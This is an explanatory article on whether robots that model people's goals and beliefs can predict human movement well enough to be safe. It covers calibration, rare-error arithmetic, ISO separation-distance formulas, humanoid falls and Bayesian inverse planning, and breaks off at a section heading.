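# Can robots that model people's minds predict human actions well enough to be safe around them?

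## What it means for a robot to predict people reliably enough

Mobile robots, robot arms, humanoids and driverless cars increasingly work within reach of people, and many of them use software to forecast what those people will do. The simplest forecasts assume that a person will continue on her present path. Others use a model of where she is heading, what she wants, what she believes and what she expects the robot to do. Engineers hope that such a model will let a robot keep clear of people without halting whenever someone comes near. Forecast accuracy and safety need separate evidence, because a robot that forecasts people well may still hurt someone on the rare occasion when a forecast fails, and moving slowly and stopping early may keep a robot from hurting anyone even if its forecasts are poor.

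### Four things a robot might predict

Suppose a care robot is carrying a cup of hot tea across a nursing home kitchen. A resident stands at the counter with her back to the robot. She is about to turn round and fetch her reading glasses, which she left on the table behind her, but a carer moved them to the windowsill while she was out of the room. The robot's route runs between the counter and the table.

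The robot might predict only her movement in the next second. It detects her weight shifting and one shoulder dropping back, and forecasts that she will move half a metre into its path. It doesn't need to know why she is turning.

The robot might also predict the person's goal. If it works out that she wants her glasses, it can forecast her walk several seconds ahead, perhaps before she starts to move.

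People act on their beliefs as well as their goals. Suppose the robot's camera has spotted the resident's glasses on the windowsill, but she will look for them on the table because she thinks they are there. A robot that combined her goal with the glasses' actual location would wrongly predict that she will walk to the window, well away from the tea. Psychologists call a mistaken belief like hers a false belief, and a good predictor must use it in place of the facts. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a robot that looks for such cases. It keeps one map of where objects are and a second, estimated map of where the person thinks they are. When an object lies too far from anything of its kind on the person's map, the robot concludes that she is mistaken about where it is and can tell her. The robot does this to help with a task, but the same comparison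 would let it correctly predict which side of the kitchen the resident will walk to.

Finally, the robot might predict what she expects of it. She may turn without looking if she has heard it come in and expects it to wait, or stand still if she expects it to pass behind her. A model of what a person believes about the robot's goals or next move is a second-order theory of mind. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes this as R thinking that O thinks that R's goal is G, where R is the robot, O is the person observing it and G is a goal.

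A person may also have no expectation of the robot because she does not know it is there. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) deals with people who are unaware of a robot or unwilling to help keep the encounter safe. Its planner sets a two-valued "danger awareness coefficient" based on the person's behavior. The simulations and trials, on a small mobile robot with an arm, also included people who act on what they expect of the robot. When the robot's forecasts ignored those expectations, both the person and the robot strayed from their best paths.

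Some evidence suggests that modelling expectations helps in slower settings. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) had people teach a card-sorting rule to a virtual learner, and analysed the results of 30 of them. One version of the learner estimated what the teacher thought it knew, and spoke up when that estimate differed from what it did know. Teachers chose more informative cards for this version than for one without the estimate. The task was turn-based, on a screen, with a small bonus at stake. A robot in a kitchen has about a second to make the same kind of estimate, and has to do it while seeing only the person's back.

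A robot that models a person's goals, beliefs and expectations can predict further ahead, but it has to make more guesses, any of which may be wrong. It may identify a resident's goal correctly but misjudge when she will turn, or predict the turn correctly but wrongly assume that she wants the newspaper. The mistake about the newspaper makes no difference for the next second, but after that it may send the robot the wrong way.

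### Theory of mind in psychology and in robotics

Predicting people in this way is called theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict what others do by attributing goals, beliefs and intentions to them. Premack and Woodruff (1978) brought the term into psychology with a study of a chimpanzee. They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly and because inferring them yields predictions about behaviour. Their chimpanzee, Sarah, watched short videotapes of an actor struggling to reach bananas, then chose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She was right on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff conceded that the result fitted other explanations. Sarah might have recognised a familiar sequence, or she might have grasped the actor's purpose and chosen what she would have done herself, without any idea of what the actor knew. They also asked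 only whether Sarah made inferences about mental states, not how accurate those inferences were, but the safety of someone standing next to a robot depends on that accuracy.

In 1983 the psychologists Wimmer and Perner published a test of whether children can distinguish a person's belief from the facts. A child watches a character put an object somewhere and leave. The object is moved while the character is away, and the child has to say where the character will look for it. According to the abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the children aged three to four pointed to the original place in both of two stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. The glasses in the kitchen pose the same problem, and a robot that predicts the person will walk to the window makes the same mistake as the youngest children.

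Roboticists began working on theory of mind around 2000. Scassellati's *Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot*, a conference paper that became a journal article in 2002, used two accounts of how children acquire the ability as a guide to building it in a robot. The work on Cog, a humanoid torso with arms and a head at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concentrated on early skills, namely telling living motion from mechanical motion and finding the direction of a person's gaze. Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, says Scassellati's paper is generally considered the first systematic attempt of its kind and links it to the ten challenges in *The grand challenges of Science Robotics* (2018). One of the ten is social robotics. A passage from that paper, quoted by Winfield (2018) in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, lists theory of mind among the three most significant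 problems in building robots that interact socially, along with modelling social dynamics and learning social and moral norms.

Researchers have since given robots versions of the children's test. *A Review of Theory of Mind and Robotics* (Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi, 2025) describes one with two small humanoid robots facing each other. One wore a blindfold, either transparent or opaque, while an experimenter moved a toy ladybird from a yellow box to a green one. The other had to answer where its partner thought the ladybird was. The blindfolded robot stood in for a person, but it could be wrong only about which of two boxes held the toy, and a resident in a kitchen can be wrong about far more.

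Researchers still disagree about what they are trying to build. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, see a "ravine" between the scientific and the engineering understanding of theory of mind. Jung makes a more fundamental criticism, arguing that people mostly adjust to each other from moment to moment rather than decoding each other's hidden states and then responding, and that what an action means depends on how the other party responds to it. Jung grants that the usual approach has brought major advances, but expects it to reach a plateau. For collisions, the objection is strongest where people react to the robot, since whether the resident steps back depends partly on what the robot does as she turns. It is much weaker once she is in mid-turn, because her momentum largely determines where she will be half a second later.

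### What safety requires beyond being right on average

A robot's average accuracy can be excellent and still be almost no guide to its safety. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters like the one in the kitchen, one person steps into the robot's path and 999 do not. A program that always predicts "she will stay where she is" scores 99.9%, but it misses the only case in which anyone could get hurt. The score also counts two very different mistakes equally. A robot that wrongly expects someone to step into its path will stop unnecessarily and perhaps annoy people, while one that fails to expect a step may spill tea on someone.

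The forecast also has to arrive in time. A robot moving at one metre per second travels half a metre while it spends half a second computing a forecast, so even a correct one may come too late for it to brake. How much warning it needs depends on its stopping distance. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanoid Factors*, a set of design principles for humanoid robots, that prediction spans very different timescales, from whether a person is about to step into a robot's path to whether someone is likely to ignore safety instructions later. A method that works well over the longer timescale may be no use over the shorter one. The robot is delayed further if nothing prompts it to consider people's beliefs. Gurney, Hughes and colleagues (2025) observed in *Theory of mind in robots and intelligent systems* that AI systems mostly reason about mental states when someone instructs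 them to, which people in a kitchen won't do.

A robot should also report accurately how uncertain its predictions are. Liu and colleagues ask that a robot's inferences about people be well calibrated as well as accurate. Suppose a robot often gives a 5% chance that a person will turn towards it. It is calibrated at that level if people turn on about 5% of those occasions. If they turn on 15%, the robot is overconfident, and any safety margin its designers based on the 5% figure is too thin.

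A robot's predictions can be calibrated on average and still be badly wrong in particular situations. Suppose 50 people turn in 1,000 encounters, and the robot always predicts a 5% chance of turning. Overall, its predictions are perfectly calibrated. But if 900 of the encounters happen in a corridor, where 9 people turn, and 100 happen beside the kitchen table, where 41 do, the true chance is 1% in the corridor and 41% at the table. The robot is too cautious in the corridor and dangerously overconfident at the table, and no figure for the whole building would show this. Predictions also have to be reliable in uncommon situations, for which developers have the least data.

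A forecast's uncertainty is useful only if it changes what the robot does. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) warns that a comfortable predicted gap between robot and person may be misleading when the robot's perception or the person's motion is uncertain. It recommends using that uncertainty to set the robot's clearance and speed. Liu and colleagues add fallbacks for when confidence drops: slowing down, making a protective stop or handing over to a human.

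### The arithmetic of rare errors

How good is good enough depends on how often the robot meets people, and on what happens after a mistake. The figures that follow are invented, to give a sense of scale. A robot has 1,000 close encounters a day and predicts correctly in 99.9% of them, so it is wrong once a day. A separate stopping system, which takes no notice of the predictions, catches nearly all of these errors and fails on one in 10,000. The rate of uncaught errors is then

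1,000 × 0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.0001 a day,

or one in about 27 years. For a single robot that sounds reassuring. A fleet of 10,000 such robots has one uncaught error every day.

The multiplication assumes that the two systems fail independently, but often they will not. If both rely on the same camera, a smeared lens, low sun or a person in dark clothes against a dark wall can make both fail at once. If 1% of the prediction errors come from a fault that also disables the stopping system, those errors alone add 0.01 a day, a hundred times the earlier total.

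| Arrangement | Uncaught errors, one robot | Uncaught errors, fleet of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No stopping system | 1 a day | 10,000 a day |
| Independent stopping system | 1 in 27 years | 1 a day |
| Stopping system that shares 1% of the faults | 1 in 99 days | 101 a day |

Better prediction does little about this. If an improved forecasting program removed nine in ten of the errors that don't come from the camera, prediction errors would fall from one a day to about one in nine days, a large improvement on any test of accuracy. Uncaught errors would stay at about one in 100 days, because nearly all of them come from the camera. A second sensor of a different kind would protect the resident more than the improved program would.

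Rates as low as these are also very hard to confirm. One uncaught error in 27 years is one in 10 million encounters. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, a tester would need about 30 million encounters with no uncaught errors, which would take one robot 82 years. Confirming even 99.9% accuracy takes about 3,000 encounters in a row without a wrong prediction. Published studies of theory of mind in robots fall far short of that number, and most of them had other aims, such as trust or helpfulness. Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, checked eight such studies and found that none reported how many interactions succeeded and how many failed. Only two had at least 100 participants.

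An uncaught error does not always injure someone, because the resident may hear the robot and step aside, turn more slowly than usual, or bump an arm that gives way. If one uncaught error in 100 causes an injury, the fleet with independent stopping systems injures someone about every 100 days instead of every day. That proportion depends far more on the robot's weight and speed, and on how hot the tea is, than on what the robot predicts. *Physical AI* (2026) treats brakes, limits on joint movement and turning force, flexible mechanisms and protective stops as a separate layer that limits the physical effect of a command after the decision-making software has approved it.

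## How robots are kept safe without predicting anyone

A robot can avoid hurting people without predicting their intentions. It can stay far enough away to stop in time, or move gently enough that a collision does no harm. Factories rely on both methods, and predicting human behaviour is useful only to the extent that it improves on them.

ISO 10218, the International Organization for Standardization's safety standard for industrial robots, covers these methods (ISO, 2025). Part 1 covers the robot as supplied by the manufacturer, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the gripper, the load and the task. The 2025 edition of Part 2 replaced the 2011 edition and added most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots working alongside people (ISO, 2016). ISO/TS 15066 is still current. ISO last confirmed it in 2022 and now lists it as due for revision.

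The 2025 edition avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be collaborative. In ISO's examples, the same arm may be harmless when it carries a box of paper tissues and dangerous when it carries a hot metal bolt. By the same reasoning, a care robot that is safe enough while carrying a newspaper may not be safe with a cup of tea.

The care robot falls outside ISO (2025), which excludes healthcare, consumer products and service robots that the public can approach, as well as the hazards of moving a robot arm around on a mobile base. The standard assumes a workplace where everyone nearby is a working adult. Limits chosen for factory staff may not protect a frail nursing home resident, even though the physics is the same.

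### Stopping, keeping away and hitting softly

The simplest measure is the protective stop. When a laser scanner, light curtain or pressure mat detects someone where they should not be, a safety circuit halts the robot without waiting for the program that plans its work. An emergency stop is different because a person triggers it by pressing a button.

Engineers classify stops by what happens to the motors' power. A category 0 stop cuts it immediately. A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the robot to rest, then cuts their power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on, but a monitoring function can cut it if the robot then moves.

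A robot that stops whenever anyone enters the area wastes a lot of time if the person is still several metres away. Speed and separation monitoring lets the robot continue as long as the gap is large enough. Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built an early version, described in *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (2012). Laser scanners measured the position and velocity of people in the robot's workspace. The system used these measurements and the robot's own movement to calculate a safe distance, then stopped or restarted the robot accordingly. The scanners tracked any moving object, so a rolling trolley could also stop the robot.

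Power and force limiting allows contact between robot and person but restricts how hard it can be. The extract from ISO/TS 15066 published by Certifico distinguishes transient contact, in which the person's body can recoil from the robot, from quasi-static contact, in which the robot can clamp part of the body against something else. The specification includes data for setting limits that, according to Control Design's *ISO/TS 15066:2016 takes a step closer to human-robot interaction*, should spare the operator pain or discomfort.

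A simple model shows how the force of a transient contact depends on speed. Treat the struck part of the body as a spring of stiffness k, and let m be the effective mass of the collision, where 1/m = 1/m_robot + 1/m_person. If all the energy of the collision goes into compressing the spring, the peak force is

F = v × √(m × k),

where v is the speed at which robot and person come together. Take effective masses of 20 kg for the robot and 40 kg for the person, and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. These are illustrative values, not limits from the standard. A collision at 0.25 metres per second (m/s) then produces about 144 newtons, roughly the weight of a 15 kg suitcase. At 1 m/s the force is 577 newtons. Halving the speed halves the force, while halving the robot's effective mass reduces it by less than a quarter.

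Clamping is a different problem, because the motors may keep pressing after the arm has stopped moving. Designers have to limit the motor force as well as the speed, and give a trapped person a way to get free.

### The protective separation distance

Speed and separation monitoring depends on one number, the protective separation distance. This is the shortest gap that the rules permit between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot. ISO/TS 15066 contains a formula for it, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 devotes a mandatory annex to the subject. With the two measurement errors combined into one term, the formula is

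S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z.

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards her. T_r is the time the system takes to react, and T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop. The table shows what each part covers, using the example of a person approaching at 1.6 m/s and a robot that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then stops in 0.3 seconds.

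| Part of the formula | What it covers | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_h(T_r + T_s) | The person's movement while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m |
| v_r T_r | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| B | The robot's braking distance, with even braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m |
| C + Z | How far she can reach before the sensor registers her, plus errors in measuring both positions | 0.20 m |
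| S | The protective separation distance | 1.09 m |

Over half of the total comes from the person's movement. The formula allows for her walking straight towards the robot, regardless of whether she wants her glasses or knows the robot is there.

This method still assumes a top speed for people. A value of 1.6 m/s represents a brisk walk. ISO 10218-2 refers designers to ISO 13855 (ISO, 2010), which gives approach speeds for walking and arm movements but does not consider running, jumping or falling. If someone ran at the robot at 3 m/s, the required gap would be 1.65 m, and a robot that kept a gap of 1.09 m would be 0.56 m too close. The method therefore relies on a prediction about people, but a much more modest one than a forecast of their goals. Engineers can check it in advance by measuring how fast people move in a particular building.

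### How a prediction shortens the gap

If the care robot predicts that the resident will stay at the counter, it sets her speed in the formula to zero, and the required gap falls from 1.09 m to 0.45 m. The robot can then pass closer to her without slowing down, which might let it through a kitchen where it would otherwise have to wait.

If she does walk towards the robot, the margin is short by that 0.64 m. Suppose she sets off at 1.6 m/s when the robot is 0.45 m away and heading for her, and the stopping system begins to react at that moment. The gap shrinks by 0.26 m in the 0.1 seconds before the brakes act. She and the robot collide about 0.08 seconds later, with the robot still moving at 0.74 m/s. Their combined speed is 2.3 m/s, which gives a peak force of about 1,350 newtons in the simple collision model. If her reach and the sensor errors take up the 0.20 m allowed for them, she touches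 the robot before it begins to brake.

This can happen only if engineers let predictions reduce the gap that the stopping system enforces. They could instead keep the gap at 1.09 m and use predictions to choose a route or a moment to cross the kitchen. A wrong prediction would then usually cause an unnecessary stop.

Slowing down also shortens the gap a robot needs, without any prediction, because the robot stops sooner and the person covers less ground in the meantime. The next table uses the same reaction time, braking force and 0.20 m allowance as before.

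| Robot's speed | Stopping time | Gap if she may walk towards it | Gap if she stands still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.3 s | 1.09 m | 0.45 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.69 m | 0.29 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.075 s | 0.51 m | 0.23 m |

At 0.25 m/s the robot needs a gap of 0.51 m, only 6 cm more than it would need at full speed if it relied on the prediction. That gap is enough even if the person turns round and walks straight at the robot.

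### Robots that fall over when the power goes off

These calculations rely on a robot being safe once it has stopped. That is roughly true of an arm with brakes on its joints or a robot on four wheels. But a two-legged robot stays upright only by continually adjusting its joints. A category 0 stop cuts the power to those joints, so the robot may fall on someone nearby.

A fall can be much more dangerous than a bump. A 70 kg robot walking at 1 m/s has 35 joules of kinetic energy. If it collapses and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 550 joules, nearly sixteen times as much. A robot 1.7 m tall can hit someone up to about 1.7 m away if it topples at full length. The separation formula has no term for falls, and the 1.09 m gap would leave her within reach.

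Agility Robotics, an American company, ran into the problem early with Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes how the third generation of Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but the robot would fall if it had trouble communicating with the controller. Next, the company put a dedicated safety computer on board and added a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that in this kind of stop, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over.

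A controlled stop needs power, working motors and functioning balance software, so it offers little protection if any of these fails. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit's onboard computer supports safety functions at "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Even with these additions, Agility kept its deployed robots behind physical barriers.

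ISO is still drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or wheels. It was a working draft in June 2025. By June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, with more review and voting to come before publication. The draft covers only the robots themselves, and ISO plans a second part on how to integrate them into a workplace. Neither part covers places open to the public.

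Agility proposed the standard and is helping to write it. The company has more experience with the problem than most, but it also has a product to sell under those rules. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards are adapting more slowly than the technology is advancing. Most of the studies focused on physical safety, and fewer dealt with standards.

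### A humanoid that sits down

Agility Robotics announced Digit 5, the fifth generation of its humanoid robot, in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (September 2026). Agility uses "cooperative safety" to mean that a robot can share a space with people at a safe distance without barriers. Digit 5 is therefore supposed to keep away from people, and the term does not imply that it would be harmless if it touched them.

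The announcement quoted in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026) says the robot responds to detecting someone by avoiding her, stopping, or "assuming a seated position". *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops down as a person comes round a corner. Both headlines compare the movement to fear. Dropping down makes mechanical sense because a robot that is already low has less far to fall and cannot topple as far across the floor. If the 70 kg robot's centre of mass could drop by only 0.3 m, a fall would release about 206 joules instead of 550.

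But sitting takes time, and the robot has to stay balanced on the way down. A video can show that Digit 5 is able to sit when someone appears, but not how often it sits soon enough. The developers' robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours in total, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. But the earlier models had to work behind barriers, so that record doesn't show how often Digit 5 would sit in time either. According to the same report, legged humanoids are less predictable than similar machines on wheels and pose a bigger risk to people nearby.

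Digit 5 also relies on AI to find people. It has to recognise someone who is crouching behind a pallet or carrying a box that hides her face, even though it doesn't have to work out what she wants. A reliability rating for the safety computer doesn't measure how often the detector misses such a person. Agility acknowledges the difficulty and says developers must measure how their AI models fail and keep monitoring them after deployment. NVIDIA, which supplies the computer that runs the detection system, says the two companies will check Digit's software and AI components against existing safety standards before final certification by a third party.

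### What stopping and slowing cannot prevent

Sensors can't measure the distance to someone they can't detect. If a person may step out from behind a corner 0.7 m away, a robot moving at 1 m/s will already be closer than the 1.09 m rule allows when it detects her. To follow the rule, it would have to approach the corner at about 0.5 m/s, whether or not anyone was there.

A protective stop may itself hurt someone if the robot is carrying hot liquid. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine care homes in 2036 where humanoids carry pots of coffee to residents. The robot in the worked example brakes from 1 m/s in 0.3 seconds, about a third of the acceleration of gravity. Under steady braking at that rate, the tea in a cup 8 cm wide would rise about 1.4 cm at the front, and sloshing could carry it higher. A cup filled to within a centimetre of the rim would spill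 towards the person the robot was stopping for. Braking half as hard would reduce the spill but increase the protective separation distance from 1.09 m to 1.72 m, so a lid would be a better solution.

Limits on force are also inadequate for sharp tools, because a cut depends on pressure. A force of 100 newtons may do no harm when spread over 10 square centimetres, but the pressure is a thousand times higher when the same force acts on one square millimetre. ISO 10218-2 has separate requirements for the shape and surfaces of grippers and tools, and for temperature. It does not cover the hazards of some loads, including molten metal and acids.

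A robot can also make someone fall without hurting them directly. A push too gentle to cause pain might unbalance a frail resident, and she could break a hip. Someone hurrying round a corner might trip over a robot that has just sat down.

### The cost of always being ready to stop

This protection usually makes a robot move slowly and stop often. Suppose the care robot slows from 1 m/s to 0.25 m/s for 2 m whenever it passes someone. Each encounter then takes eight seconds instead of two. Over the 1,000 close encounters a day assumed earlier, the delay adds up to 100 minutes, not counting time spent at a standstill. In a narrow kitchen, the robot might have to wait until the resident left.

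Marvel (2013), in *Performance Metrics of Speed and Separation Monitoring in Shared Workspaces*, proposed a way to assess both sides of this trade-off, safety and productivity. Barriers have a drawback too, because they take up floor space. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Bloomberg that a warehouse can't surround each of 150 robots with a "10-by-20" set of plexiglass walls. If those dimensions are in feet, the enclosures would cover about 2,800 square metres.

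A driverless car could hardly drive at all on most city streets without some prediction of who is likely to cross. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 1.7 seconds to stop, plus perhaps 0.1 seconds to react. In that time, a pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s can cover almost 3 m. If the car assumed that anyone on the pavement might step out, it would have to stay 3 m to the side of every pedestrian or slow down for each one.

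## Inferring a person's goals and beliefs from movement

A robot that cannot keep clear of everyone has to work out who is likely to cross its path, and people's movements so far are one clue. Inverse planning works backwards from a person's observed actions to the goals and beliefs that would make those actions sensible, whereas ordinary planning starts with a goal and finds the steps that lead to it.

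The method comes from research on how people understand each other. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum described an early version in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005) and tested the method against human judgements in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). The 2009 paper opens with a woman walking down a street who suddenly turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind, or posted a letter and rushed off to her next errand, or she may be behaving erratically. Her movement doesn't show which explanation is right, so the method gives each one a probability.

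### From steps to goals

Suppose the care robot has to infer where the resident at the kitchen counter is going. Its engineers first give it a list of possible goals, called the hypothesis space, which here contains only the table and the window. Each goal has a starting probability, or prior, which might reflect how often she goes there.

The robot then calculates how good each available move would be for each goal. Baker and colleagues used a grid on which a figure could stay still or move in any of eight directions. They penalized each move in proportion to its length and also penalized standing still, so the best plan was the shortest route around the obstacles.

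People don't always take the shortest route. The model therefore assumes only that they choose better moves more often:

P(a | g) = exp(β × Q(a, g)) / Σ exp(β × Q(a′, g)).

Here P(a | g) is the probability that a person with goal g takes action a, and Q(a, g) is the value of that action for that goal. The sum covers every available action a′, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality coefficient, β, sets how closely the modelled person follows the best route. She moves at random when β is zero and almost never makes a detour when it is very large.

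Bayes' rule then combines these probabilities with the priors:

P(g | actions) ∝ P(actions | g) × P(g).

A goal becomes more probable when it makes the observed actions more likely than the other goals do. To forecast the next move, the robot averages that move's probability under each goal, weighted by how probable the goal is. For example, the robot might assign a 95% probability to the person heading for the table and 5% to the window. If a person heading for the table steps left with probability 0.9, and a person heading for the window does so with probability 0.2, the forecast probability of a left step is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 86.5%.

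β strongly affects how quickly the robot becomes sure of the resident's goal. Suppose she can make one of two moves at each step. One is a metre better for reaching the table, and the other is a metre better for reaching the window. The robot starts with even odds on the two goals and sees her choose the move that favours the table three times.

| β (per metre) | Chance that she picks the better move | Robot's probability for the table after three steps |
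|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 82% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 88% | 99.8% |

She moves in the same way in every row. If engineers set β too high, the robot will be overconfident about people who wander, and may reduce its safety margins after seeing only three steps. The value of β also depends on the model's units, so engineers can't reuse a value from a model that counts grid squares in one that counts metres.

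### Ninety-five per cent sure and wrong

In a simple example, the same two goals start at even odds, and each step the resident takes has a likelihood of 0.8 if she is going to the table and 0.3 if she is going to the window. After one step, the robot's estimate of the probability that she is going to the table is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. After two steps it is 88%, and after three it is 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.3³), or 95%.

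A person walking briskly covers about 2 m in three steps, which take 1.3 seconds. By then she may already have crossed the robot's route. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) points out that most methods for inferring goals are passive, meaning they infer what someone intends only after she has acted. Updating on every camera frame would not fix this. If a program treated ten frames of a single footstep as ten separate steps, it would calculate odds of about 18,000 to 1 when the evidence supports odds of less than 3 to 1.

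Suppose instead that she wants to leave by a door on the far side of the table, and the door is not on the robot's list. Her first three steps are the same as if she were going to the table, so the robot again calculates a 95% probability that she is going there. It predicts that she will stop on the near side, so it sets off round the far side, and she walks into its path.

The robot can't detect the mistake from its own uncertainty, because Bayes' rule only divides probability among the goals on the list. If the list had included the door, with the same prior and a likelihood of 0.8 per step, the robot would have given the table and the door about 49% each and would have had good reason to wait.

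The robot can become confident in one goal even when her movements fit none of the goals on its list well. If the likelihoods were 0.08 and 0.03 instead of 0.8 and 0.3, her three steps together would be a thousand times less likely under either goal, but the robot would still reach 95% because the ratio between the likelihoods would be the same.

Adding "something else" to the list of goals helps with some of these cases. If it has a prior of 10% and the two listed goals have 45% each, and it makes all nine moves on the grid equally likely, its effect depends on how well the listed goals explain the person's steps. When each step has likelihoods of 0.08 and 0.03 under the listed goals, the probability of "something else" rises to 36% after three steps, which is enough to justify slowing down. When the likelihoods are 0.8 and 0.3, it falls below 0.1%, because walking towards the door looks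 just like walking towards the table. The extra entry therefore helps detect strange behaviour, but not ordinary behaviour with an unlisted purpose.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues describe a physical version of this problem in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018). A person pushes a robot arm to keep it farther away from her, but the arm's model of her preferences doesn't include distance from her. The arm therefore treats the push as evidence about a preference that its model does include, and changes its behaviour in a way she did not intend. Bobu and colleagues propose that the arm estimate how relevant a correction is to the preferences in its model, and learn less from the correction when its relevance is low. In a user study with a real arm, this reduced unintended learning. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and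 Physical Corrections* (2020) applies the idea to demonstrations as well as pushes.

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) goes further by letting the robot add goals to its list. It estimates β separately for each goal it knows, as a measure of how well that goal explains the person's behaviour. If every estimate is below a threshold, the robot concludes that a goal is missing, learns it and adds it to the list. Once it has learned that the door is a goal, it can better predict the next person who heads there. But it learns this only if the first person's movement fits the known goals poorly enough to put every estimate below the threshold.

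### How well the method matches human judgement

The 2009 experiments used animations of small circles moving through a maze with three marked goals. Baker and colleagues told 16 participants that the circles were intelligent aliens. Each of the 99 clips stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. A model that allowed the goal to change partway had a correlation of 0.97 with the participants' average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. For a model with a single fixed goal, the correlation was 0.82.

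A much simpler rule, based only on the alien's latest move, scored 0.96. Under this rule, the alien's goal was whatever it had just moved towards. The rule went wrong mainly when the latest move was ambiguous but earlier ones were not. In some clips, an alien walked round a wall when it could have taken a short cut through a gap to goal B. Participants then rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, but under the simple rule the two were about equally likely. This suggests that full inverse planning is worth using in a robot only in the minority of situations where a person's earlier path reveals something that her present direction doesn't.

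These correlations measure agreement between a model and the people watching. They don't show that either was right about the mover, because the experimenters had drawn the paths. A robot that matched human observers perfectly could therefore still make all the mistakes they make.

### Adding beliefs

The model so far assumes that people know where everything is. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, extended it to infer beliefs and desires together. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, developed and tested a fuller version. It adds two stages before the choice of action: what the person can see from where she stands, and how seeing it changes what she believes. She then chooses moves that would be good if her beliefs were true. In simplified form,

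P(b, g | actions) ∝ P(actions | b, g) × P(b | what she has seen) × P(g),

where b is a belief about the world.

With this formula, the robot can allow for the resident acting sensibly on a mistaken belief. While the resident was out of the kitchen, the carer moved the resident's glasses to the windowsill. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the resident wants her glasses and a 20% chance that she wants the newspaper, which is on the table. The robot gives a 90% chance that she thinks the glasses are on the table too. Steps towards the table have the same likelihoods as before, 0.8 if she is going there and 0.3 if she is going to the window.

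| | Using only the facts | Allowing for her belief |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that her first step is towards the table | 40% | 76% |
| Likeliest goal after three steps towards the table | The newspaper, 83% | The glasses, 78% |

Knowing her belief helps most before she moves, because a prediction based only on the facts would send her to the window. After three steps, both versions predict that she is going to the table, so inferring the wrong goal has little effect on the forecast of her path. The goal matters again when she arrives, because a person who has come for the newspaper will probably pick it up, but one who finds that her glasses are missing may turn round and search the room.

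Baker and colleagues tested the model on stories about a student choosing between food trucks. In one, the student walks past a Korean truck to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Observers concluded that the student wanted Mexican food and had wrongly believed that the Mexican truck was behind the building, although it was not on campus that day. Across 73 scenarios rated by 16 people, the model's correlation with their judgements was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. For a version in which the student could hold only true beliefs, the correlation was 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs.

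A rule based on motion cues did almost as well as the full model on beliefs, at 0.77, but much worse on desires, at 0.62. In a second experiment, 176 people watched someone search for food carts that only the searcher could see, and worked out where the carts must be. The full model reached 0.91 and the motion rule 0.61. The motion rule thus did much worse than the full model when observers had to infer what they could not see, as a robot must when something blocks its camera.

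The researchers left five of their original 78 food-truck scenarios out of the first analysis because the student in them behaved irrationally, but a robot in a kitchen has to cope with irrational behavior too. The researchers also suggested that people may assume others are more rational than they really are, even if people plan well when walking to get food.

### Robots that look for false beliefs

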